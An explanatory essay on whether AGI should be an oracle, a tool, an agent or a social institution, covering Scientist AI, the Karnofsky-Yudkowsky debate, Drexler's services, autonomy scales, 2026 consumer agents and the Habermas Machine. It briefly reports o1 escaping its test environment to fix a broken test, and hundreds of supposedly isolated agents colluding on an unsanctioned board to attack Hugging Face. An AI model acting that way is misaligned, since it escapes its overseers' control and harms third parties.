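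LawZero would first use Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems. As Be Giant describes it, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that another system's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk were too high. People would define harm and set the limit in advance, but nobody would read each estimate before the software acted on it.

Bengio and colleagues decide whether an AI system should withhold an answer by comparing the log-odds of harm, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), with and without that answer, where *p* is the probability of harm. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 percent increases the log-odds by 1.10, while one that raises it from 40 to 42 percent increases them by only 0.08. With a limit of 0.5, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds ten times as much risk in percentage points.

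### Whether an oracle could be human-level

According to reading notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called building an oracle that can answer ordinary-language questions on any subject "AI-complete", meaning that it is as hard as building general AI. Answering a question about a river or a pension requires knowledge, language and an understanding of what the person wants. People who could build such an oracle could probably also build a human-level machine, but the oracle itself might lack some human abilities.

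The table covers the main abilities on the lists by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues.

| Ability | What an oracle could show by answering | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning | Nearly everything on a written test | Very little |
| Perception and attention | Describing a picture or recording that comes with the question | Deciding where to look next |
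| Metacognition | Giving accurate odds and admitting ignorance | Going to find out |
| Planning and executive functions | Writing a plan and predicting where it will fail | Carrying out the plan and changing it when something goes wrong |
| Learning and memory | Using examples supplied with the question | Practicing, and remembering the lesson next week |
| Social cognition | Predicting how someone will feel about bad news | Breaking the news and staying to comfort them |

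Scientist AI's Predictor outputs only probabilities, but Bengio and colleagues point out that software could use these to write ordinary text one word at a time, as a language model does. The Predictor could therefore supply the probabilities needed to write a letter or a short story, though the software would choose the words.

The Predictor fails most clearly on memory. It keeps no record of earlier questions and learns from new events only when developers retrain it on a larger dataset. On the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, it would get none of the 10 points for long-term memory storage, so it could not score above 90 percent, and their definition of AGI requires 100. This limit comes from LawZero's design, since an oracle by Bostrom's definition could remember every conversation and still only answer questions. If people described each day's work to it, such an oracle could also learn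 a job from their accounts.

Planning and social behavior are harder for an oracle to supply because they involve acting. An oracle could tell a manager which of two employees is likely to resign and what might persuade her to stay. To persuade her itself, it would have to choose its words for their effect on her. Bengio and colleagues want to keep that kind of aim out of the Predictor, since a system good at influencing people this way could also manipulate those who consult it.

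Even if the definition left out physical skills, an oracle without memory or aims of its own would fall short of human-level cognition. A paralyzed person who can only reply to questions still remembers yesterday, wants things, and can decide to change the subject or refuse to answer.

Whether an oracle counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter excludes oracles because it requires "highly autonomous systems", and Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition excludes them because it requires autonomous self-control. Gubrud's definition excludes an oracle that needs people to run the mine or fly the airplane. Burnell and colleagues would compare an oracle with people on all ten faculties, so the result would depend on how many of the tasks required it to act over time. An oracle with a memory might match a typical adult on every question about what to do, but it would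 still fall short if AGI means matching people across the whole breadth of cognition, including planning and dealing with others. Developers could close much of that gap by adding a harness that acts on the answers, but the whole system would then be an agent.

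## AGI as a tool, and the case that tools turn into agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI could work like Google Maps. The service scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings to see another, or decide not to go. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. An agent would calculate the best route in the same way and then drive it.

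A tool such as a map service resembles an oracle in that a person decides what to do with the result, but the tool has no goals to restrain. Karnofsky thought that writers on AI risk usually pictured an oracle as a machine that had its own goals and that its owners either locked in a box or designed to want to be helpful.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action *A* would maximize some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. A tool then displays *A*, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries *A* out.

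Suppose a hospital that wants to treat more patients each week gives a program a year of staffing records. The program calculates that moving two nurses from nights to afternoons would allow forty more appointments. A tool would show the manager this plan and show that few nurses would remain at night, while an agent would change the schedule itself. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can have the program display the plan instead of carrying it out, without changing the rest of the program.

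Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default because nearly all the software he knew of could run as one. IBM's Watson, for instance, could list its best answers with a score for each instead of playing *Jeopardy!*. He thought a tool AGI would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

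He also considered what would happen if the program needed more data. It could explain what it wanted and why, and people could collect it. Once they saw that some kinds of request were always harmless, they could let the program skip the review for those. That is a sensible way to run a tool, but it gradually turns the tool into an agent as people grant more permissions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that both the calculation and the display are harder to make safe than they sound. Google Maps doesn't compare every possible route, and a program planning something more complicated couldn't compare every possible plan. It would have to search for a good one, and the result would depend both on what the user wanted and on which plans were easy to find. Researchers needed about thirty years to show that 20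 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, although anyone can check a single solution by turning the cube. A program that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own software. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool AGI would be much like an agent on the inside, and that its designers would need the same safety expertise.

The display is a problem because people cannot follow every good explanation. Deep Blue's full explanation for recommending a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Doctors could not check for themselves that a recommended DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer. The designers would therefore have to specify what counts as a helpful report, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious specifications fail. If they reward accurate predictions, the program might make a self-fulfilling one, such as a prediction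 of certain death that leads a patient to give up hope and die. If they reward good results instead, the program might give false reports that bring those results about.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) later suggested a way around part of this problem, by distinguishing advice chosen for its results if the client follows it from advice chosen to make the client follow it. Suppose an operation would improve a patient's health by 80 points on some scale, and 30 percent of patients agree to it after a calm description but 90 percent after a frightening one. A program that maximizes the average improvement among everyone it advises scores 24 with the calm description and 72 with the frightening one, so it is rewarded for frightening people. A program that counts only the improvement among those who accept scores 80 either way. Drexler warns that companies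 may still prefer the first program because persuasive advice sells.

Yudkowsky also rejected the claim that software usually waits for a person. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Karnofsky had generalized from the small part of software that people see. This is a good objection to his forecast, but it doesn't show that a tool AGI is impossible, since each of these programs acts only within a very narrow range.

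### Why people replace tools with agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people will choose agents over tools because agents are more useful and, separately, that acting makes a system more intelligent.

Agents are more useful partly because a person slows the work down. Suppose an insurance program takes nine minutes to assess a claim and an employee takes one minute to approve the result. Removing the employee would cut the total from ten minutes to nine. If a better program needs only nine seconds, the total is 69 seconds, and the employee accounts for 87 percent of it. Removing the employee would now make the process almost eight times as fast. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is that

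speedup = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*),

where *f* is the share of the original time that the person takes and *s* is how many times faster the machine's part becomes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double its speed.

The person may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players consult chess programs during the game. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

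A simple model shows how this happens. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

If the reviewer catches half the errors and spoils 1 percent of the correct answers, review reduces an error rate of 10 percent to 5.9 percent but raises an error rate of 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. Such a reviewer does more harm than good when the program's error rate is below about 2 percent.

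Both calculations leave out things that favor tools. The insurer could avoid long delays by paying more reviewers to process claims in parallel. An average error rate also gives every mistake the same weight, but a reviewer who occasionally spoils a routine payment may still be worth employing if she prevents one ruinous mistake a year. And speed doesn't matter for many decisions that people make rarely, such as choosing a surgeon, because they can spend an evening comparing the options.

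Gwern argues more broadly that people want results. They use driving directions to get somewhere, and many would rather have a car that took them there. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's original essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described following the same progression at work, first writing a program that answers a question and then, once the answers prove reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

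A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a program looking for the best plan will consider all the resources its owner has, and that the program itself is one of the most effective. The best plan may therefore be to put the program in charge. The owner can still refuse, but a good tool would have given strong reasons to agree.

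A tool can also change the world when people take all the actions. Gwern's example is Braess's paradox, in which a new shortcut makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute per 100 cars. If the drivers split evenly, each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes. A navigation app then starts recommending a side street that links the two narrow roads and takes almost no time to drive. Each driver saves time by switching to it, so eventually everyone does, and both narrow roads then take 40 minutes. The trip now takes 80 minutes, but the app's advice is still accurate for each driver, because going back to an old route would take 85.

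### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second claim matters more for AGI. If it is right, a tool would be less capable than an agent even at answering questions, and a developer who refused to build agents might never produce a human-level system.

One mechanism is choosing what to learn from. Suppose researchers want to know the temperature at which a vaccine spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range. They would need on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures. A system that chose each temperature itself could test the middle of the range, discard the half that the result ruled out, and repeat. Ten tests would be enough, because halving the range ten times leaves less than a thousandth of it.

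Another mechanism is trial and error. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that studied only those movements could not learn to grip. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what went wrong and adjusts can make progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from records of past games. Self-play then raised it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions absent from those records.

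Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it doesn't show that the agent would be better by any useful amount.

The examples show that choices improve learning, but Gwern defines actions broadly, including a neural network's choices about its own computation, such as which part of a photograph to examine or how long to work on a hard question. A map service could make choices like these and still leave the driving to people. The vaccine program could print the next temperature to test and let a technician run the test, which would add little work when only ten tests are needed.

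AlphaGo practiced by playing far more moves than people could have carried out by hand, but it played them on simulated boards. Its developers could then have used it only to show players good moves. A system that learns by acting therefore need not act in the world once it is trained. This approach is less helpful for skills that are hard to simulate, such as calming an angry customer or running a building site.

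Language models are evidence against the stronger form of the claim. Drexler observed in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a 2023 update to his report, that they had acquired broad knowledge and skill by predicting text, "without striving and acting". Developers have since improved them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The results so far suggest that a system can become very general without acting, but that practice helps it carry out long tasks.

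That practice may also produce agents by accident. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The case shows that a capable system may use its permissions in ways nobody planned, so it is risky to grant them one at a time without checking how they combine. It doesn't show that a system limited to displaying text would escape, since o1 could do so only because the test let it run commands.

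### Many services and no single agent

In 2019 Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a way to get the benefits of AGI without building one general agent. People would instead have a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. The collection would be general because it would include services for developing new services. If a shipping company needed software to inspect hulls and none existed, the development services would define the task, train a system, test it and deliver it.

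Some of these services could be agents. Drexler's example is the self-driving car, which acts on its own but only to complete a journey. The manufacturer can also combine the experience of all its cars and send improved software to each of them, so no car has to learn individually. If 100,000 cars each drive for one hour, the developers gain more than eleven years of continuous driving experience.

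Drexler also saw safety advantages. Engineers can test each component separately, limit what it knows, and decide whether it remembers past jobs. They can also have several independent systems propose designs and others look for flaws. Such independent checks would be harder to arrange with a single agent that did everything. He concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value", since services could do what people want, such as driving cars and curing diseases.

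The main objection is that a single integrated system would do the work better, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*. Structured systems tend to arrive first because they need less computing power, but in computer vision and language processing, large networks trained on the whole task later overtook them. Shah expected general agents to overtake structured systems in the same way once someone could build them.

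Drexler had answered that separate components can still share information closely, and that a component often learns more by training on more than a single job. For example, a system that learned only from driving might respond badly to a child chasing a ball into the road, because it would rarely have seen this happen. A separate model of human behavior could learn from playgrounds, where children chase balls all the time, and the car could use that model. He also wrote that one of the services would coordinate all the others, so a user wouldn't notice that they were separate.

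Both answers have weaknesses. The playground example shows that broad experience is valuable, but one large model can have broad experience too. A coordinating service that breaks a goal into steps, assigns them and responds to the results would be an agent by most definitions. Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

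By 2023 he had partly changed his mind. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that one general system would be too complex to build. He now thought general agents would probably be built, and more easily than he had expected. His description of how people use AI has held up better. For example, a law firm and a software company may rent the same general model and give it different instructions, documents and limits, so that each gets a bounded service.

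### Tools that act under human control

Some writers use "tool" to mean something that people control, whether or not it acts. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said on television that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Anoush Margaryan replies that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can monitor and reflect on what it does, and that machines currently can do none of this. Margaryan adds that calling machines agents, or even collaborators, hides the power of the people who design and control them.

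Part of this disagreement is about words. A program that books flights over many steps is an agent in the engineering sense, which doesn't require moral responsibility. But it could fail Margaryan's test, and if it booked the wrong flight, the customer would be right to blame the company. Margaryan's definition doesn't settle whether such a program is safe, because software that doesn't reflect on anything can still spend someone's savings.

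The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI too, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. Companies can use the methods that already keep other complex systems safe, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a program can access, without having someone approve every step.

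For example, a shop might let a program pay refunds of up to $50. Employees would check one refund in a hundred, and the program would stop if the day's total passed $5,000. Nobody would have to approve each payment, so Gwern's argument about slow reviewers would be much weaker. But the limits only protect against problems that someone foresaw. A fraudster could make a hundred claims for $49 each and trigger neither limit.

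Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They also think that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible when the company itself is harmed by the mistakes, but less so when the harm falls on its customers or other people.

### A scale of autonomy

Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI framework has a second scale, which describes how people use a system rather than how well it performs. It runs from Level 0, where a person does everything without AI, to Level 5. The table applies the levels to someone with a painful knee who needs to see a doctor.

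| Level | What the AI system does | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | Finds nearby clinics in a search | Compares them, phones one and makes the appointment |
| 2: Consultant | Reads the clinics' websites and her insurance rules when she asks, and recommends one | Decides whether to accept the advice, and books |
| 3: Collaborator | Works out a plan with her, suggests seeing a physiotherapist first, and fills in half the form | Changes the plan because she can't drive, completes the form and sends it |
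| 4: Expert | Runs the process, contacts clinics and picks an appointment | Describes her symptoms and comments on the choice |
| 5: Agent | Notices from her messages that the knee still hurts, books a visit, pays the deposit and moves a meeting | Finds out afterward, unless the system needs to ask her something |

Mistakes can do more harm at each higher level. If the search lists a closed clinic, the patient wastes a phone call. If the agent misreads a joke about her knee, it may send her medical history to a clinic she never chose and charge the visit to her card. The system also needs more access at each level, from a search term at Level 1 to her messages, calendar, health records and bank card at Level 5.

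Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people should use. A system that can arrange the whole visit could also be used only to recommend a clinic. The patient might want the AI to act as an agent when moving a routine check-up by half an hour, but only as a consultant when she has to choose a surgeon. For some tasks she might prefer no AI at all, as a driving examiner does when testing a learner.

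*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same argument by showing how a developer could have one agent, with a fixed model, tools and working environment, handle the same request at five levels of autonomy. The paper names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The consultant here is a person whom the agent asks for advice, whereas for Morris and colleagues the consultant is the machine.

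On either scale, a system could be an AGI and still be a tool. Morris and colleagues say outright that AGI isn't necessarily autonomous, although OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition. But a tool AGI would still have some abilities that its owner chose not to use.

### Consumer agents in 2026

Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would be a tool by default looked reasonable for about a decade. Around 2023, commenters discussed it in the online forum thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models were much more general than the tool camp had expected but "extremely non-agentic". Another predicted that companies would build agents unless they coordinated not to, and promised to admit a serious mistake if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series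 of actions without people or keep learning.

The second commenter was right about actions well before the five years were up, though continual learning has advanced less. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions, and on December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. Meta has a similar agent called Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

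Dots act through whatever accounts the user connects, so each user partly decides how much power to hand over, though it can be hard to tell how much that is. Connecting an email account lets an agent answer invitations, but many websites send password-reset links by email, so the same permission may give the agent access to other accounts. *Defining AI Agents* describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they didn't know how far it would go, which the researchers called "prompt gambling".

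These products support Gwern's claim about demand. Many people want software that acts for them, and large companies are competing to supply it. But the figure of 10 million accounts doesn't show how many people let Muse spend their money, and Meta can advertise it to its huge existing audience. Someone may also use an agent to buy groceries and still want only advice about a mortgage. Better evidence would be how many users connect a payment account, how much they let the agent spend, and whether they keep using it after it first makes an expensive mistake.

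Sales are much weaker evidence about whether a system must act to be intelligent. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or send email through a harness, so removing the harness largely turns the agent back into a tool. Consumer products don't provide the comparison needed to test Gwern's second claim. Researchers would need to train two systems with equal amounts of computing, one only on fixed data and the other partly through its own actions, and then compare how well they answer questions.

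Dots and Muse also fit awkwardly on the autonomy scale. In 2023, Morris and colleagues gave an autonomous personal assistant as their example of Level 5, and expected it to need an AGI at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Companies now sell personal assistants that act on their own, though no one has shown that any system performs that well on most cognitive tasks. But the scale was meant to describe when a level of autonomy would work well, and a company can sell an agent before then. Morris and colleagues also require a Level 5 system to do what its user wants without constant supervision and to know when to ask. Nobody can tell from launch dates or the number of accounts whether Dots and Muse can do that.

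### Proposals to build tools instead

If customers and competition favor agents, keeping AI systems as tools would probably require rules. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks systems by how little they depend on input from users and code from developers, and argues that the risks grow as people give up control. It opposes only the fully autonomous systems at the top of that scale, so its position would still allow agents that work within limits set by people.

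The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and companies to build powerful tools instead. His rule would still allow systems with one or two of these properties, such as AlphaFold, which is highly intelligent but narrow, or a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can only drive. To enforce it, Aguirre proposes limits on developers' computing power and strict legal liability for anyone who builds a system with all three properties.

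More recent government proposals concern control rather than tools. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the agreement would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. An agent could satisfy such rules if people could monitor and stop it.

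Users can turn a powerful tool into an agent by adding a harness, which is a problem for any rule that permits such tools. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for customers who do this and cut them off, but it can't do that with a model whose files anyone can download. Limits on computing power would avoid this problem by restricting how capable the tools become, but the tools would then lose some of the usefulness that led Karnofsky to recommend them.

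## AGI as an institution through which people deal with one another

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that a large model resembles a market or a bureaucracy more than a mind, because it lets its users draw on what millions of others have written. On this view, using a model is a way of dealing with other people, whereas those who picture AGI as an oracle or a tool imagine only a machine and its user.

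They call such a model a social technology, a systematic way of organizing relations among people. Markets, bureaucracies and elections are older examples. Herbert Simon, who studied governments and companies as well as AI, thought people need such arrangements because the world is too complicated for any one person to keep track of.

The economist Friedrich Hayek's standard example was the price. If frost kills half of Brazil's coffee plants, beans become more expensive, and a café owner in Oslo orders fewer of them without hearing about the frost. The price is a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some features of something complex and discards the rest. Election results and figures for gross domestic product are also coarse-grainings.

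### How a model connects its users with other writers

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) explains that a language model's answer is a sample of the kind of text that would follow the user's prompt. Most prompts are new, so the model has to treat different-looking passages as similar, which statisticians call smoothing.

Suppose someone asks for a letter applying for work as a night baker, and the training text contains no such letter. A much-simplified model might give cooks' letters a weight of 0.6, nurses' letters 0.3 and accountants' letters 0.1. If 40 percent of the cooks, 70 percent of the nurses and none of the accountants wrote that they didn't mind working at night, the chance that the new letter will include this is

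0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45.

A real model doesn't store letters or sort them so neatly, but its smoothing also determines whose experience the applicant draws on and what gets left out. A detail that only bakers would think to mention probably won't appear.

On this account, the applicant is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during its later training. A programmer who asks for help with a script is dealing with people who answered questions on the forum Stack Overflow. Shalizi notes that researchers with access to a model and its training data can partly trace these links by calculating how much particular documents influenced an answer.

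Shalizi also retells a story of Simon's in which a group of people served as the computer. In January 1956 Simon and Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part of the program, or supplied one part of its memory, whenever another part called for it. Together they proved the theorems, although the children were nine, eleven and thirteen.

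The comparison with a market is weaker in what the other people get back. The grower gets money and a reason to plant more when the café owner buys coffee, but the earlier applicants get nothing when the baker sends off his letter, and most of them never agreed to take part. In this respect a model is more like a library, and Farrell and colleagues call it a cultural technology as well as a social one. They recognize that writers and the companies that distribute writing have conflicting interests, since each wants to pay the other as little as possible. They worry that the few companies that own large models will keep most of the benefits.

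### What a price, a census category and a model leave out

Farrell and Shalizi extended the argument in 2026 by asking what different coarse-grainings discard and who gains or loses as a result. The table compares three such coarse-grainings.

| Coarse-graining | What it keeps | What it loses | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of coffee | How scarce coffee is compared with what buyers will pay | Why it is scarce, and any harm from growing and shipping it | People who live with the pollution |
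| A census category | How many people fit the description | Differences within the category, and people who fit two categories or none | Small groups whose needs disappear into a larger one |
| A language model | Common patterns in the training text | Rare cases, new events and things nobody wrote down | People with unusual problems or less common languages |

In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it, and this coarse-graining cost some farmers money. In a simplified example, top-grade wheat had to score at least 60 for quality and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while anything worse sold for 90 cents. A farmer whose wheat scored 58 got 90 cents. The owner of the grain elevator could then mix it with an equal amount that scored 62, sell all of it as top grade and keep the extra ten cents on each bushel of the farmer's wheat. The farmers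 were angry, but they had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system was cheating them.

A model's losses come largely from training that rewards good results on average. If 99 percent of requests are routine, a change that improves routine answers by one point and worsens the rest by 50 points still raises the average, by 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 points. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations, and worry that models could make culture more uniform. As a remedy, they suggest building groups of models that have different perspectives and debate one another.

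People have ways to correct older coarse-grainings, such as prices and census categories. A government can tax carbon emissions so that the price of coffee reflects some of the harm from shipping it. A census office publishes its categories, so a group that doesn't fit can campaign for a new one. Language models are harder to correct because many of the distinctions inside them don't match any human concept, so people who lose out may not be able to say what is missing.

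### Whether the agents of 2026 refute this view

Farrell and Shalizi argue that if large models are social technologies, it is a category error to treat them as agents in the making. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thought fearing that the models would become uncontrollable made about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogs going feral.

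But unlike card catalogs, some AI systems are clearly agents in the engineering sense. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

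Farrell and colleagues have a stricter standard. They describe intelligent agents as perceiving and acting on a changing world, building new models of it, revising those models as evidence comes in, and thinking up new goals. In 2025 they said all AI systems were very far from this. They saw no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't get there, but they didn't think making language models larger would be enough. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and checked its predictions against what happened, so AI systems are no longer very far from building and revising models in this way.

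Defenders of the view could reply that the harness does the acting and the model only produces text. That keeps the claim about models intact but makes it much less relevant to AGI, since people have to deal with the whole system. The reply also fits newer models less well than older ones, because developers now train models to complete tasks as well as to imitate human writing. Shalizi notes that further training can deliberately move a model away from the patterns of the text it was first trained on.

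A better reply is that institutions also do things that nobody in them intended. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes an older essay in which Shalizi describes markets and bureaucracies as having a "drive" to expand but rejects "purpose" as too human a word. A bank run can ruin a sound bank even though none of its customers wants that. Similarly, 700 agents could carry out an attack without any single mind directing it, and an investigator would learn more by asking which rules and incentives led to it than by looking for one.

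This is good advice about what to study, but it doesn't establish a category error. A category error is something like asking how much Tuesday weighs. It makes sense to ask whether a system chooses steps toward a goal, and for many systems in 2026 the answer is yes. Something can also be both an institution and an agent. Thousands of people deal with one another through a large corporation, which also signs contracts, sues its rivals and pursues profits.

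### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine worked with people who had agreed to take part, unlike job applicants, who don't know they are helping anyone when their old letters end up in training data. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, using a language model that is now very outdated.

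Participants, usually in groups of five, each spent five minutes writing privately about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then wrote many possible statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to simulate an election. The participants ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised statements for them to rank. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

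To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as a mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a fairly narrow margin over amateurs. The mediators' statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words compared with the machine's 126, but participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

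Groups also became less divided. In one of the three main experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinions about Brexit did not change. The sessions did not include the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear.

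In the main experiments, minorities made up an average of 29 percent of divided groups. By comparing texts, the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own opinions moved toward the majority more often than away from it.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this influence was only an average. For example, three of five people might rank "lower the voting age" first, "try it in local elections" second and "keep it at 18" third, while the other two rank them in reverse. "Lower the voting age" would beat each alternative by three votes to two and win the simulated election, even though two people like it least. The paper proposes a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. If each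 side could strike out its least favorite statement, only the trial in local elections would remain.

Other critics doubt that a popular statement shows real agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment could not distinguish people who had reasoned their way to common ground from people who had merely accepted a convenient wording. Participants' own reports give this some support, since they said their views had not changed in 60 percent of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in only 30 percent. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They suggested that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement, and that such a statement can still be useful when they draw up proposals later.

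Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, which may also have led them to view the process more favorably. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants judged the process partly by how objective they believed the AI to be. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a person had written the statements.

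*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Habermas did not argue that people should organize their discussions around consensus. The objection is strongest when a group needs to hear an uncomfortable argument, and weaker when it only needs to make a decision by a deadline.

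The main attraction of AI mediation is that it could involve far more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay by the Habermas Machine team, gives the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years of consultation to revise, whereas a model can read a thousand opinions at once. But the experiments involved only small groups, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that models' summaries underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model receives the contributions. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to do their own reading and writing, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for them instead.

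### Agents that bargain for their users

AI representatives could also negotiate deals. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that transaction costs do much to shape how people organize business. These are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that others keep their promises. Much of the cost is human labor, so agents that did this work cheaply would make many more agreements worthwhile.

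Suppose that 200 people live near a concert hall, and each would pay $10 for the music to stop an hour earlier. Stopping earlier would cost the hall $1,200, so a deal would leave $800 for the two sides to share. If reaching an agreement with each resident takes $6 worth of somebody's time, the negotiations cost $1,200 and the deal isn't worth making. Agents that could negotiate for 50 cents per resident would cut that cost to $100 and leave $700 to share.

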